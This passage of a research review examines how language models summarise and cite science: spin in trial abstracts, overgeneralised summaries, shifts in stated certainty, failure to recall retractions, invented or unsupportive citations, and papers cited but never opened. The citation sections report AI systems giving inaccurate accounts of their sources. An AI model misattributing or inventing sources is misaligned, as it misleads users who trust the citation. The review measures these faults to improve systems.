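| Other results | More patients benefited from A, though chance could explain the gap; responses to A lasted longer | Treatment failed after a similar time on both drugs, and similar shares of patients died; responses to A lasted longer |
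| Conclusion | A is at least as effective, some results slightly favour it, and it gives patients another option | A was not more effective |

Both versions of the abstract contain the same hazard ratio. Its interval is compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate of progression on drug A to a 14% higher one, so the data don't support "at least as effective". The rewritten conclusion, "not more effective", is also imperfect because it seems to rule out the possible 26% reduction. The safest wording is that the trial did not show A to be more effective. A model that interpreted the interval correctly could write that sentence from either abstract.

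### How spin affects models

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 pairs of abstracts like this one, all from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes. Boutron's team had made the rewritten versions for an earlier study. They kept each within 25 words of the original's length and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A", so a model couldn't rely on information about a drug from its training.

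When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%, while some of the weakest models gave every abstract the same label.

The models also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, and spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average. In the earlier study, spin raised clinicians' and cancer researchers' ratings on the same question by only 0.71 points. Spin affected every model's ratings more than the experts', even when the model was good at spotting it, so a model that can recognise spin evidently doesn't allow for it unless asked.

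Part of the models' reaction may be reasonable, because some pairs of abstracts differ in their facts as well as their wording. One trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The published abstract stressed a higher detection rate among women with mildly abnormal test results, 14.4% against 11.4%. The rewritten abstract gave the rates for all the women, 21.8% against 19.9%, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 from the published abstract and 3 from the rewritten one. A reader of the published abstract would have to open the full paper to learn that the overall result was unconvincing. But the experts in the earlier study lacked the same information and changed their ratings much less.

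Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. The 22 models summarised every abstract for a ten-year-old, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. Ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No lay readers took part, and the gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which wrote the summary, so its true size is uncertain.

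Simple changes to the prompt helped:

| What the model received | Extra points for benefit due to spin |
|---|---|
| The abstract and the question | 3.38 |
| Also its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Also the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| An instruction to look for spin first and then answer | 1.14 |

Telling a model to look for spin first takes almost no effort, so developers could reasonably include the instruction in any system that reads trials, though it may not always work this well. Yun and colleagues repeated the test with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The average effect of spin was smaller, at 1.99 points. The instruction helped less than before, and using a model's own verdict didn't help at all.

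All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, which may well do better.

### Checking a trial against its plan

A model that reads only the abstract can't detect an outcome that the authors left out. It needs the trial's plan, which researchers usually publish in a register before they start. Comparing the two takes judgement because the same outcome can appear under different names. For example, "glycaemic control" in the paper matches HbA1c, a blood test for long-term sugar levels, in the plan. But if the plan lists "pain severity and knee range of motion" and the paper reports only "pain", part of the outcome is missing.

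Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on 2,496 pairs of planned and reported outcomes. A vote among three models was right 90% of the time, but answering "different" every time would have been right 79% of the time. The vote found 79% of the true matches, and 76% of the pairs it called matches really were. Older language programs that other researchers had trained for this task did better, though on an easier version of the data. The tested models had at most eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards, and the researchers suggest trying larger ones. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained invented details, so a person should check before accusing anyone of switching outcomes.

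### Stronger claims in the abstract than in the discussion

Reading the whole paper may also give a model a more cautious version of the finding. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (May 2026) had the open model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections. The sample covered eight journals from one publisher, with 193 to 2,955 usable articles from each. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Only the humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

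No person checked these ratings. Thelwall argues that this wasn't necessary, because the aim was to learn how strong a claim looks to a model. That is fair, but the ratings therefore can't show whether the abstracts overstated the findings or the discussions understated them. Still, a system that has read only the abstract should lean towards the weaker of two wordings.

Machine-learning abstracts may also contain fewer hedges than they used to. *SciZoom* (2026) compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. The frequency of words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while that of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed. One plausible explanation is that authors now use language models to edit their drafts and the models delete the hedges.

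Assertive verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate" are not a reliable sign of overstatement. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which scores researchers' claims for overstatement, finds that the most overstated claims contain slightly fewer of these verbs, but more words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly".

### Retracted papers

Reading a paper carefully is of little use if the journal has retracted it. In April 2026, Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested whether models can recall retractions from their training. The test used 161 papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media and had been retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave three open models, without web access, each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the paper had been retracted.

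GPT-OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of the retracted papers as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three models failed to recognise the same 125 papers as retracted. The set consisted of famous cases, so the models would probably do worse on obscure ones.

Models often gave wrong reasons for correct answers. Gemma 3 recognised that a well-known superconductivity paper had been retracted, but attributed the retraction to data fabrication and results that others couldn't reproduce. The journal's notice was about the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. A user who repeated the model's explanation could be accusing the scientists of fabrication, which the journal never alleged.

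The models rarely made the opposite mistake. When they saw the titles and abstracts of papers that were not retracted, they made 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 usable answers. Some of these claims included an invented retraction notice with a journal, a volume and a list of plagiarised articles.

The test also shows why an online check should work. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted papers, each with "RETRACTED:" at the start of its title. When the models received the full texts, eight of their nine answers about these papers were correct, so they can evidently use the label if they see it. A search system can open the journal's page, and it can also look up every paper in a database of retractions before the model reads it. Thelwall didn't test assistants with web search, so it is unclear how often they run such a check without being told to.

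Having a model look for mistakes in the text is no substitute, because a model that objects to almost every paper can't help users decide which ones to distrust. Thelwall also asked the models whether papers contained "clear errors" in their methods. Gemma 3 reported some in at least 97% of the papers from every journal, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in more than 90% of those from most journals. In a spot check of 30 papers, some of the reported errors weren't errors, and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point.

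### How models widen a finding

Even when a paper is sound and its wording careful, a model may state the finding too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original texts. They collected the summaries between January 2024 and March 2025, mostly from abstracts in leading medical and general science journals. They looked for three changes:

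- **From particular people to a whole category.** Linguists call an unquantified statement about a category, such as "coffee drinkers have healthier hearts", a generic. It leaves open whether the claim covers some, most or all coffee drinkers.
- **From past to present tense.** In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats. GPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
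- **From description to advice.** One group of authors wrote that their results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in certain heart patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it "should be considered" as the preferred diet.

The best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Each percentage is the share of summaries containing at least one of the three broad forms, minus the share of original abstracts that already did. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one, compared with 93 of LLaMA's summaries under one of the prompts, which gives the 73%. The 26% comes from DeepSeek with a simple request for a summary.

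The Claude models had the lowest rates, from −1% to 20%, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But not every Claude model did much better than its rivals. With the simple prompt, 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries contained a broad claim, compared with 41 from ChatGPT-4.5.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest by specialists for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). As with the press releases, the odds ratio overstates the difference in frequency. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, this ratio would mean that 83% of the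 models' summaries did.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the odds of a broad claim 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy has the same effect as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its lowest rate of broad claims (4%) under this prompt.

Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, seemed to help. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Developers can change this setting, but most chatbot users can't.

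### Is a broader sentence a mistake?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, an undated newsletter post, Grawitch objects that the study measures departures from an abstract's wording, which may not be errors. Abstracts in elite medical journals are among the most cautious texts that scientists write. The same scientists generalise freely in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to explain what a result means. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that generics and the present tense are sometimes justified and useful, and they did not assess whether the broader claims were true.

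The objection fits some of the examples better than others. In one abstract, aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin after hip or knee surgery. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests" enoxaparin is more effective at preventing clots, which most doctors would probably accept as a fair restatement. It did worse with a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that two specific doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", omitting the doses and the 26 weeks and adding a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

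Whether the change matters also depends on how readers understand it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in different forms. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered the rating by about a third of a point. Lay readers took generics more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) or biomedical researchers did (by 0.48). So lay readers may take a scientist's generic more broadly than the scientist meant it.

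ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the generics even higher ratings than the lay readers did. When asked for the best way to report a single finding, 64% of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often because it was clear and confident. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched those of the people.

The best way to judge a broad sentence is against the question the user asked. By Wikipedia's rule for single studies and reviews, "coffee drinkers have healthier hearts" would be a mistake in an account of the nurses' study, even if it happened to be true. Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for summaries of particular texts, so they had good reason to judge the summaries against those texts. But their percentages measure how often models changed the scope of a claim, not how often the models made false claims.

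*Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a news item about the study from Utrecht University, the first author's institution, omits that distinction and reports that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

### Certainty in 2026 models

No one seems to have fully repeated this study with 2026 models. Grawitch tried the study's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalisations did not reliably appear, but he tested only one paper.

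*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, June 2026), the closest larger test, measured whether models change how certain a finding sounds, which is related to scope but not the same. The researchers asked models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers or report them in the style of *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. On a sample of 240 pairs, its judgments were closer to the average view of human readers than a typical individual reader's were, although the readers often disagreed with each other.

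These are the results for the largest model from each of three companies when it wrote in the newspaper style:

| Model | Certainty changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Claude therefore didn't repeat its good 2025 results on this task, in which GPT-5.4 was much less likely than Claude to strengthen a claim. When GPT-5.4 changed a finding's certainty, it usually made the finding sound weaker, which can also mislead readers if the evidence is strong. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed from the papers in certainty in 24% of cases, though the journalists weren't working from the same instructions.

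The problem remained when models weren't asked for a newspaper style, which invites bold writing. Five smaller models changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the findings when they were only paraphrasing them. Working from 500 whole abstracts, they made 11% to 23% of the claims sound more certain, which was 3 to 11 times as many as they made sound less certain. Nobody has checked that last measurement against human judgment.

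Telling models to preserve certainty only partly solved the problem. Belem and colleagues added this instruction to two others, to keep the meaning and to avoid unsupported content. With all three, the share of newspaper-style versions with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Models then weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, which removes the bias on average, but a user who reads one answer can still get a distorted version.

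Models changed the certainty of findings more often at a temperature of 0 than at higher temperatures, usually increasing it. Peters and Chin-Yee had found the opposite effect of temperature. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so developers can't rely on either and should test the setting on their own systems.

Repeated rewriting matters when one agent summarises for another. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but the change to sentences from X-ray reports kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the X-ray sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An agent that passes on a finding should include the original sentence so the next agent doesn't have to work from a paraphrase.

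It isn't clear why models do this. Belem and colleagues checked whether models strengthen claims they already agree with, and found no such relation. Both teams suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident answers. Models may also have learned the habits of science journalism from news stories in their training data.

### Judging how strong evidence is

A model also has to judge how much a paper's results should change anyone's mind. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models became more confident when the evidence was more detailed, more recent or from a more credible source, but their answers did not always become more accurate. They also performed poorly on explanations that reached the right answer through guesswork or faulty reasoning.

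*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a more demanding test, a benchmark called EDB-Bio built from real experiments in three areas of biology. Each question states a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. The researchers know the result of that test but hide it from the model.

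Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were reasonably good at ranking. Given one hypothesis that the direct test supported and one that it didn't, each would give the supported one the higher probability about three times in four. Their actual probabilities were poor. The benchmark scores them with the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²

where p is the model's probability and the outcome is 1 if the test supported the hypothesis and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Half of the hypotheses were true, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

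Part of this failure comes from the test's design. The models mostly gave probabilities that were too low, which might be sensible in ordinary research, where more than half of such hypotheses may fail. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true modestly improved their probabilities but made their rankings worse.

Regardless of their starting point, all the models that the researchers had not specially trained overreacted to new evidence. Evidence that doubles the odds of a claim, like the first news story about the nurses, should move someone from 20% to 33%. A model whose updates are twice as large as they should be, on the researchers' logarithmic scale, would multiply the odds by four and move from 20% to 50%. The worst model, a version of Qwen3 without the special training, made updates about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less.

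The models also disagreed with biologists about which evidence was most relevant. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements closer to the question. After special training, a version of Qwen3 made updates of nearly the right size, so training can at least partly correct the fault.

EDB-Bio presents evidence as short, structured records, so the models didn't have to find the results in a paper or see through an author's spin. Real papers should be harder. But a language model doesn't need to work out a probability unaided if a GRADE rating already exists.

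### When the paper is not enough

None of these experiments compared a model's answers from papers with its answers from digests of the same papers, which would be the most direct test of the "original paper first" view. Many of the faults would affect answers from either source. A model that changes "was associated with" to "lowers" when summarizing a paper would presumably do the same with a press release, after the press officer has already strengthened the claim. This is a reason to distrust a model's paraphrase of any source. Where it can, the model should copy the verb, the number and the group of people directly from the paper.

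Spin is another reason to use reviews, because a reviewer who appraises a trial can notice that its conclusion doesn't match its primary outcome. Yun and colleagues cite studies that found spin in reviews too. When there is no review, the model should base its answer on the numbers in the trial's results section and treat the authors' conclusion as one interpretation of them.

*NEJM Journal Watch* is an exception to the rule of preferring the paper. By Peters and Chin-Yee's measure, a doctor in early 2025 would have done better to read the specialists' digest than to ask ChatGPT-4o to summarise the full article. Few digests are written by specialists, and newer models may have closed the gap. But when a model finds such a digest, it could follow the expert's wording and check the numbers in the paper.

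## What AI search systems cite, and how often the citation is wrong

A search for the finding about coffee and nurses might return the paper, the press release and several news stories. No study seems to have counted how often AI answers cite each of these for the same finding. A researcher could do so fairly easily with the Cardiff team's matched sets of papers, releases and stories, by asking a model about each finding and recording which version it cites. For now, the best evidence comes from studies that sort citations by type of website.

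### Papers, official sites and blogs

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 real questions to ten models with web search. The questions came from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask about subjects from medicine to programming. Of the 761,495 citations that the researchers could assess, 29% were to blogs and social media, 21% to company websites, 18% to official institutions and 9% to research. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official sites, while Claude Haiku took 32% from blogs.

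The share for research is low partly because many of the questions weren't about science. The count may also miss papers, since it includes only pages that a program could open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 7% to 17% of the links in answers to academic questions led to pages that block automated visitors, mostly at academic publishers. Forums often block such visitors too, so the count also misses some weak sources.

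AI search systems cite research papers more often when the questions are about health, politics and the environment. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 such questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in *Synthetic Sources?*. The 25 most cited sites received 24% of all citations. Of those citations, 33% went to government sites, 15% to Wikipedia, 15% to academic sites, 9% to social media and very few to news outlets. The government share includes PubMed Central, a free archive of research papers run by the US National Institutes of Health. Counting it as academic would raise the academic share to about 28%. Neither study shows how many of the cited papers were original studies rather than reviews.

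### How the choices differ from Google's and Bing's

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while Google and Bing listed 10.3 on their first page of results. Of all the website domains that turned up, 37% appeared only in AI answers and 38% in both kinds of results. By that count, about half of the domains that AI engines cited were missing from the first pages of Google and Bing. (The paper's introduction gives the missing share as 37%, apparently because it treats the figure as a percentage of AI-cited domains only.)

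Pages from the AI engines were easier to read, averaging 14.6 on a scale of American school grades, compared with 18.2 for pages from the traditional engines. A preference for readable text could favour an explainer page over the paper it explains. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare pages about the same finding, and most queries were about entertainment, society and sport.

They also conclude that every AI engine except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than traditional search does, but their figures show this clearly only for Copilot and Gemini, whose median sites ranked about 3,900th and 3,800th in the world by traffic. The median was 746th for Google and 2,412th for Bing, and Perplexity and Google's AI Mode fell between those two. Google found in its own work on trust scores that popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. ChatGPT cited Reuters and AP more often than Google or Bing did.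 Other outlets reprint these agencies' stories, so ChatGPT sometimes gets closer to the original source for news.

### Scoring the cited pages

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, tried to measure the quality of sources directly. They ran 100 queries, including shopping questions, factual claims and debates, through eight language models, Google and three search tools built for AI. A language model then graded the 3,996 resulting pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

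- relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality, which count one and a half times as much as the others
- freshness and clear layout
- whether the author and the owner are accountable, and the reputation of the site

| Rank | System | Overall, out of 100 | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Site reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 | 89.1 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 83.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
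| 3 | Gensee | 81.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 7 | Google | 79.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 79.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | Perplexity Sonar Pro | 78.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 12 | Tavily | 78.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-5 has a clear lead because its pages are accurate and come from reputable sites, not because they are more relevant. The order of the other systems means less, because their scores are close together. On 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, the grading model's grades differed from theirs by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average, depending on the measure. One of the five researchers, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with the company behind Gensee, which came third.

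The benchmark can't show whether a system avoids exaggerated retellings. A page scores 5, the maximum, for factual accuracy if it backs its claims with primary sources, and the grader apparently reads only the page. The digest that states "Coffee protects your heart" could therefore score 5 by linking to the nurses' paper.

Jin and colleagues also found that the search tool can matter as much as the model. A non-reasoning DeepSeek model scored 70.1 with Tavily and 76.0 with Gensee. The reasoning version scored 75.8 with Tavily, so switching search tools helped about as much as adding reasoning. Combining reasoning with Gensee gave only 74.1. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between companies rather than between models from the same company. Search engines might explain this, since a company's models usually share one, but they also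 share training methods, and the result can't separate the two.

### Machine-written sources

Language models wrote some of the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

The true share may be higher because Pangram, which made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. A machine-written page isn't necessarily a bad source, and some of the flagged pages were in PubMed Central. Pages that a model has written from a press release are a greater worry, because an assistant that cites one adds another retelling, and its answer may be even further from the paper.

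### Two tests with political news

Two news audits from 2026 give different impressions of how well chatbots choose sources. In NewsGuard's election test, 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan sites. In NPR's test with foreign propaganda, chatbots did better than search engines. The results are compatible because an answer can cite a partisan site for an accurate fact or to correct it. An auditor therefore has to check what an answer uses each site for, as well as count the sites it cites.

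### Four attribution errors

Even a well-chosen source is of little use if the citation is wrong. A citation can be wrong in four ways, and each would look different to a reader who follows the link.

| Error | Example | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The answer cites a coffee study that nobody has written | Usually an error page |
| Unsupported claim | The answer cites the nurses' paper for a claim about tea and cancer | A real paper that doesn't contain the claim |
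| Credit to a copy | The answer cites a repost of the nurses' paper | The right text, perhaps without later corrections |
| Unopened paper | The model reads only the digest but cites the paper | A real paper, perhaps with more cautious wording |

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, tested how accurately eight AI search tools identify news articles. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. Google could find every excerpt within its first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

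Few people use an assistant to trace a quotation, and all of these tools have since changed. The test is still useful for comparison because its examples include both invented links and citations that credit a copy instead of the original.

### Invented references

In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages. Rao and colleagues later measured the problem on a larger scale, mostly with models from 2025. They visited each cited link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. They classed dead links without a copy as invented, although the archive misses some real pages.

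Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't work and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which searches many times and writes a long report, had the worst result. In a separate set of academic questions, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4% in mathematics.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues let three models check their links with a short program and replace those that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, often because a website blocked it, but most of those pages probably existed.

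Newer agents invent few references when they have good search tools. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had agents answer unsolved biomedical questions using PubMed and other scientific databases. Only 0.7% of the agents' 4,863 citations did not lead to a real record.

### Real references that don't support the claim

One of Jeong's examples shows why a working link isn't enough. A model wrote that an mRNA vaccine's efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 "remained ~91%", and cited a paper by its PubMed number. The number belongs to a real paper, but that paper is about eyes and doesn't mention a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but a reader couldn't have checked either from the citation.

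An estimated 15.9% of the biomedical citations that led to a real paper didn't support the claim, based on a language model's judgments. Using a model from a different family lowered the estimate to 10.6%. Jeong suggests that such errors may be more dangerous than invented references because the working link makes readers trust the claim, though no experiment has tested this.

The rate is much higher in long research reports. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on research questions and compared each claim with the page it cited. The table shows some of the results.

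| Model | Links that worked | Claims that the cited page supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% |

Nearly all the links worked, but the last column doesn't show that miscitation is declining. Claude Sonnet improved from one version to the next, while Claude Opus and GPT-5 got worse. Invented references seem to be getting rarer, at least in the best systems, but the evidence doesn't show the same for unsupported claims. These models have since been replaced, and their successors may do better.

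Part of the high error rate comes from strict scoring rules. If a report puts one citation at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. A model's own comment on the evidence can then count as an unsupported claim. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about.

Searching more made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect the models lose track of which fact came from which page. Claude's percentages seem to be based on only a few dozen citations, so its decline is less certain than GPT-5.4's.

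Seo and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they counted citations instead of searches. As answers cited more pages, the share of citations that misrepresented their source fell from 35% to 28%, while the share from unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. Across all answers, 31% of citations misrepresented their source and 27% were from unsuitable sources. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8% of the time but misrepresented 42% of its sources, while Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30% of the time and misrepresented 12%. So SourceBench's winner isn't necessarily the best system to rely on, because a model can find a good paper and still misreport it.

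### Why the error rates differ so much

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, found that 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. The implied error rate of 20% to 60% is far above Jeong's 11% to 16%, but the studies used different systems, questions and judges. *DeepTRACE* relies on a language model whose verdicts correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) finds that automatic checkers agree on which claims a source supports, but disagree on which claims to flag as errors. Error rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

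These checks may also miss exaggeration. Onweller and colleagues pass a claim if its facts are "supported or consistent" with the page. The claim "Coffee cuts heart disease" is arguably consistent with a paper that reports less heart disease among coffee drinkers, so a lenient judge could accept it.

Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale with intermediate levels for cases such as claims that have lost an important qualifier. Yet their judge, a small model called GPT-4o mini, rated most citations as either fully supported or fully fabricated. It seems at least as likely that the judge missed small changes as that lost qualifiers are rare in AI answers. In tests by Belem and colleagues, models often changed how certain a finding sounded, even when they were only paraphrasing it. The judge's verdicts agreed well with people's overall, but that doesn't show how it handles a change from "associated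 with" to "cuts".

A more basic problem is that a citation can accurately reflect a bad source. If an answer says that coffee protects the heart and cites the digest, the digest fully supports the claim. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. Seo and colleagues come close, but they judge reliability only by the type of source and the subject of the question, so they would rate a careful blog post by a statistician the same as a careless one by a coffee seller.

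### Credit to a copy

In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of articles for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. The Tow Center doesn't give an overall rate for citing copies. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers, but that figure includes mistakes other than citing copies.

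No one seems to have measured this error for scientific papers, which often exist in several versions. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that ResearchGate, where researchers post copies of their own work, was among the most cited sites. For most questions a copy is as good as the journal's version, and it may be the only version a model can open. But the copy may lack later corrections, so a system could read it, check the journal's page for corrections and cite both.

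### Papers cited but not opened

How often an AI system cites a paper after opening only a digest is also unknown. The error is hard to detect from outside because the paper is real and may well support the claim. In the nearest measurement, Strauss and colleagues compared the citations in GPT-4o's answers with its search logs from spring 2025 and found that about 7% of the cited pages weren't in the logs. The model may have cited them from memory, but OpenAI may also have removed some pages from the logs before sharing them. The figure covers pages of all kinds, so it isn't a rate for papers.

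A match between the answer and the paper doesn't show where the answer came from either. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can agree with a retrieved passage because it already knew the fact from its training. To test for this, the researchers change the passage. If a model answers "Paris" with a passage that names Paris, they replace it with one that names Rome and see whether the answer changes. An auditor could do the same with the nurses' study by giving a model a digest with an altered number. If the model repeats the altered number but cites the paper, it evidently relied on the digest.

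Shared mistakes, the best clue that one site copied another, can also reveal without an experiment that an answer came from a digest.

Strauss and colleagues want developers to publish a standard log of every page a system retrieves and every page it cites. If the log also recorded how much of each page the model received, a program could flag any paper that the answer cites but the model never opened. Developers could then reward models in training for citing what they read.

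## Which source models believe when sources disagree

A citation shows which page a model credits, but not how it chose between pages that disagreed. Suppose a search returns the nurses' paper, which reports on 5,000 nurses, and a blog that puts the number at 50,000. The model should use only one of these numbers in its answer. In many experiments, researchers have given models conflicting documents and recorded which version the models repeated. Here, "believes" means only that a model repeats a source's version.

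### Relevance before references

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used controversial yes/no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages on both sides. A model saw one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and had to answer from those two texts alone. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported. For example, if a paragraph is paired with six opposing paragraphs, each in both orders, and the model gives its answer in nine of the 12 trials, its win rate is 75%.

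Relevance to the question mattered much more than style. Win rates rose substantially when the researchers just added an opening line saying that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone left win rates unchanged or slightly lowered them. A digest headed "Does coffee protect your heart?" would therefore have had an advantage over the paper it summarised, and the paper's reference list would not have helped.

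These results are mainly of historical interest because the models tested, which included LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, have long since been replaced. The models also never saw the pages' web addresses, so they couldn't have favoured a good publisher.

### What a source's name adds

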